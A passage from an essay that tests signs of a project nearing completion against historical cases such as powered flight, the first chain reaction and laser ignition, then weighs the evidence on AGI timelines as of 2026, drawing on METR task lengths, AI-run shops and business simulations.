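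Large funding commitments are an imperfect sign that a project is close to completion. Investors usually examine a project before paying for it, and money buys staff and tests, but the Wright brothers spent only about $1,000 before their first flight. The US War Department gave $50,000 to their rival Samuel Langley, whose airplane fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States did an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until government money arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent radium for his neutron experiment, but Union Carbide wouldn't lend him $2,000 worth of graphite for the next one. When a government committee met in October 1939, the Army's representative argued at length that wars are won by morale rather than weapons. The physicist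 Eugene Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut, and the representative agreed to the $2,000. The committee eventually promised $6,000.

### Scoring the signs

The next table shows grades for projects about three years before they succeeded, based on what people knew at the time. The Covid-19 vaccine took less than a year, so it is graded seven months before it succeeded. Powered flight is graded at the time of Wright's speech, two years before the first flight and four before a practical airplane. A forecast date that moved earlier counts as having held. "Part" means a sign was partly present, and a question mark means the sign didn't apply or the evidence is too thin to grade it.

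| Project | Graded at | Date holds | Full-scale version works | Trend near threshold | List shrinks | Insiders more optimistic | Large sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1903) | September 1901 | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | No |
| Chain reaction (1942) | December 1939 | ? | No | No | Yes | Part | No |
| 180 GW of solar panels (2015) | January 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes |
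| Falcon 9 booster flies again (2017) | April 2014 | ? | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Covid-19 vaccine (2020) | May 2020 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Laser ignition (2022) | December 2019 | No | Part | No | Part | ? | Yes |
| AI wins Olympiad gold (2025) | July 2022 | Yes | No | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Driverless taxis in ten areas (2026) | July 2023 | No | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes |
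| Starship reaches orbit (2026) | September 2023 | No | Part | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Starship's upper stage flies again (unfinished) | December 2026 | No | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion power plant (unfinished) | December 2026 | Part | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes |

A sign that a project is close to completion is useful only if projects far from completion usually lack it, so a test of the sign has to include some of those projects too.

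| Project | Graded at | Time left | Date holds | Full-scale version works | Trend near threshold | List shrinks | Insiders more optimistic | Large sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flies 48 times a year | 1978 | Never happened | No | Part | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion power plant | 1995 | At least 31 years | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| X-33 flies | 1998 | Never happened | ? | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes |
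| Laser ignition | 2009 | 13 years | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxis in ten areas | Early 2016 | 10 years | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Counting only the clear cases of "Yes" in the nine finished projects and these five gives the following totals.

| Sign | Projects near success (of 9) | Distant projects (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Date holds | 3 | 1 |
| Full-scale version works | 2 | 0 |
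| Trend near threshold | 1 | 1 |
| List shrinks | 4 | 1 |
| Insiders more optimistic | 3 | 4 |
| Large sums | 5 | 4 |

Projects near success had 2.0 signs on average and distant ones had 2.2, so the number of signs doesn't help to tell them apart. A shrinking list and a working full-scale version separated the two groups best. Optimistic insiders and large sums of money were more common among the distant projects, probably because ambitious projects need both to get started.

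Even the better signs were sometimes misleading. In 2009 the managers of the National Ignition Facility had a finished laser and simulations of a capsule that ignited, so their list of remaining problems looked short, but it left out most of what went wrong over the next decade. In 2019 the facility's results showed no rising trend and it had no believable date for ignition, yet it achieved ignition three years later.

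Fourteen cases are too few to prove much. If the signs were assigned to cases at random, at most one of the five shrinking lists would fall among the distant projects about 38% of the time, and both working full-scale versions would fall among the near ones about 40% of the time. Someone else could reasonably change several of the grades, and it's hard to grade a project fairly when you know how it ended. Some of the cases are also different stages of the same project, so they aren't independent.

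### AGI in December 2026

AGI clearly shows three of the six signs: forecast dates are no longer being pushed back, insiders are optimistic, and companies have committed enormous sums. Two of those three were more common among projects that were far from completion. AGI only partly shows the other three signs, including the two that best identified projects close to completion.

Forecasts for AGI moved later in 2025 and have mostly moved earlier in 2026, but they haven't settled. In July 2026 Wiblin estimated that the year's evidence had shortened his timeline by about one year, and he thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. Christiano, then working for the US government and writing in a personal capacity, said in March that the arrival of transformative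 AI within one to four years would fit existing trends. He no longer saw any strong quantitative indicator that it wasn't coming soon and described forecasters as "flying blind", which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

Wiblin puts the AI industry's investment in 2026 at roughly $600 billion. Rental prices for computing power are some evidence that customers want what this money buys. Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost about 50% more in July than in December, even though the world's supply of AI computing power was tripling every year. Insiders also seem to mean what they say. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to find ways of managing the speed of AI development, even though many of them would lose money if their companies slowed down.

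The best-known trend is the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. METR defines a task's length as the time a human professional would need, and counts a length as within reach if the AI succeeds at least half the time. The longest length within reach doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July, the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to find their limit.

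If the true figure in July was 16 hours and it doubled every four months, AI would reach a working month (about 170 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) around November 2028. At the older pace, the dates would be mid-2028 and August 2030. But there is no agreed threshold for AGI, and nobody has shown that either length amounts to it.

The measure also makes AI look more capable than it is in several ways. The tasks are clearly specified, and the people who were timed on them had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the code well might take only a tenth as long on some tasks. If that were true of all of them, the AI would be 3.3 doublings further behind, or about 13 months at the current pace. By METR's rule of thumb, models that succeed half the time on tasks of a given length always complete a third of them, sometimes complete another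 third, and never complete the rest. A company can have the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes until it succeeds, but it still needs people for the tasks the AI never completes.

The list of problems to solve before AGI has changed more than it has shrunk. In 2023 Newman noted that AI was succeeding at tasks that needed no background and took a person a few minutes. He doubted that bigger models of the same kind would handle long, creative projects. AI can now do a day's worth of programming, so at least part of his list has been solved. Wiblin's list includes learning from few examples, original insight, and whether training AI on tasks that a computer can check will make it better at tasks that a computer can't check.

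AI can produce original results without any obvious flash of insight. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May went through possible approaches one by one, as Wiblin describes, and succeeded with a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. AI has solved hundreds of other open problems since then. But nobody knows whether automating AI research would require a star researcher's insight or whether many fast, merely competent AIs could do it.

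AI may still be speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported that Claude writes 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that each employee produces eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Its judgment about research is less impressive. AI systems compared the research directions suggested by Anthropic's Mythos model with those the company's researchers had chosen. They judged the model's suggestion better in 64% of cases where the researchers later decided they had taken a wrong turn, but in only 20% of cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

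Mythos looked like an acceleration, with six months' worth of progress in three. But over the next two months progress returned to its usual pace, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily. Wiblin thinks the jump came mostly from the model's unusual size.

Even a company that automated all its research staff might not progress much faster, because it would still need chips to run experiments and train models. Wiblin infers from what Anthropic published about Mythos that the company thinks computing power matters much more to its research than staff. Anthropic's research team has already grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress.

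A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet progress in the field had stayed roughly constant because the problems had become harder. AI could likewise do a large share of the work without speeding up progress. But METR's newer estimate, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, suggests otherwise.

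The evidence that AGI is near is weakest for whole jobs done in real conditions. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined tasks from 44 professions, graders now prefer an experienced professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the graders are AI systems. But on AA-Briefcase, a test that involves a month's worth of work with thousands of messy files, Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

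The AI Village, which gives AI models small projects to carry out in the real world, has also had modest results. Its models have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and organized an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Early models forgot what they were doing, and people had to step in. Newer ones do better but still spend too much time planning instead of acting. Wiblin points out that no existing test can show whether AI is improving faster at messy work like this or at clearly defined tasks, so the gap could be closing or widening.

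Running a business is even harder for AI models. In a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500 and a vending machine. They now finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the simulation's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The company that opened the AI-run café in Stockholm has also put Claude in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Claude handles daily business fairly well but does almost no strategic planning. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. In about three months, the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of the rent.

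Many new shops run by people lose money too, so these failures don't prove that AI is far from running one. Wiblin says if AI-run shops began to make a profit in competition with human managers, he would see that as strong evidence that AI was getting close to doing entire jobs. This is the kind of test Grace recommended, because anyone can check the accounts and Wiblin named the test before knowing the result.
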